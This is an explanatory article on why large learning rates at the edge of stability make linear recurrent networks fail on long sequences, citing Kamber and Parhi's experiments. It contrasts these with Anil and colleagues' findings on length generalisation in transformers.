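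Each prediction is therefore a weighted sum of all the items so far. The influence of an old item depends on how many times the network has multiplied the hidden state by the first matrix since reading it. Training on short sequences determines the influence of recent items only. In a network with two hidden units that trains on predictions from at most two items, two solutions could look like this:

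| Steps since the item | Influence, eigenvalues 0.5 and 0 | Influence, eigenvalues 1.2 and −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 19.2 |

Both solutions make the same predictions on the training sequences. On longer sequences, the second makes wrong predictions, because an eigenvalue above 1 makes the influence of old items grow without limit.

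Kamber and Parhi trained a network with 128 hidden units to predict the next in a series of noisy measurements from 4, 8 or 16 earlier ones. They used full-batch gradient descent on 16,384 sequences, with the same starting weights for every learning rate, until the training loss was within about 0.0000001 of the lowest possible value. They then tested the network on sequences of 10,000 measurements and compared its errors with those of the best possible predictor.

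Runs at η = 0.016 and 0.017 stayed below the edge of stability and came close to the best possible predictor. Every run that reached the edge of stability failed on long sequences, either settling at a higher error or diverging. Among those runs, larger learning rates led to flatter minima, worse failures, and a larger leading eigenvalue in the first matrix, counting only eigenvalues that affect the predictions. The runs were full-batch, so the step size alone caused these differences.

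Kamber and Parhi derived a formula for the sharpness of these minima, but they have not proved why larger steps lead to larger eigenvalues. They suspect that training with large steps can't settle at minima with small leading eigenvalues because those minima can't be very flat. Even if that is right, it would only rule out small eigenvalues and would not explain why the eigenvalues at the end of training are as large as they are. They also showed that rescaling can make a minimum with any given leading eigenvalue arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions.

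The result is about extrapolation to sequences longer than those in training. On sequences up to the training length, all the minima make identical predictions, so the learning rate has no effect on ordinary test error.

For transformers, Kamber and Parhi cite the opposite finding, that large learning rates improve length generalisation, and credit it to *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Anil and colleagues fine-tuned language models to judge whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Models with the same architecture, the same training data and roughly the same loss on familiar lengths could perform very differently on other lengths, depending on the learning rate and batch size. In their discussion, Anil and colleagues attribute the differences to these settings in general and do not claim that larger rates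 are better.

The two kinds of network also fail for different reasons. Transformers do not multiply a hidden state by the same matrix at every position, so a single eigenvalue above 1 can't make their errors grow in this way. In another test, Anil and colleagues trained models on 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% within that range and no better than guessing outside it. They concluded that the models had probably counted the ones and matched the count to an answer, which does not work for new counts. A change in learning rate that alters which rule a transformer learns could therefore help it on longer inputs, even if the same change makes a recurrent network unstable.
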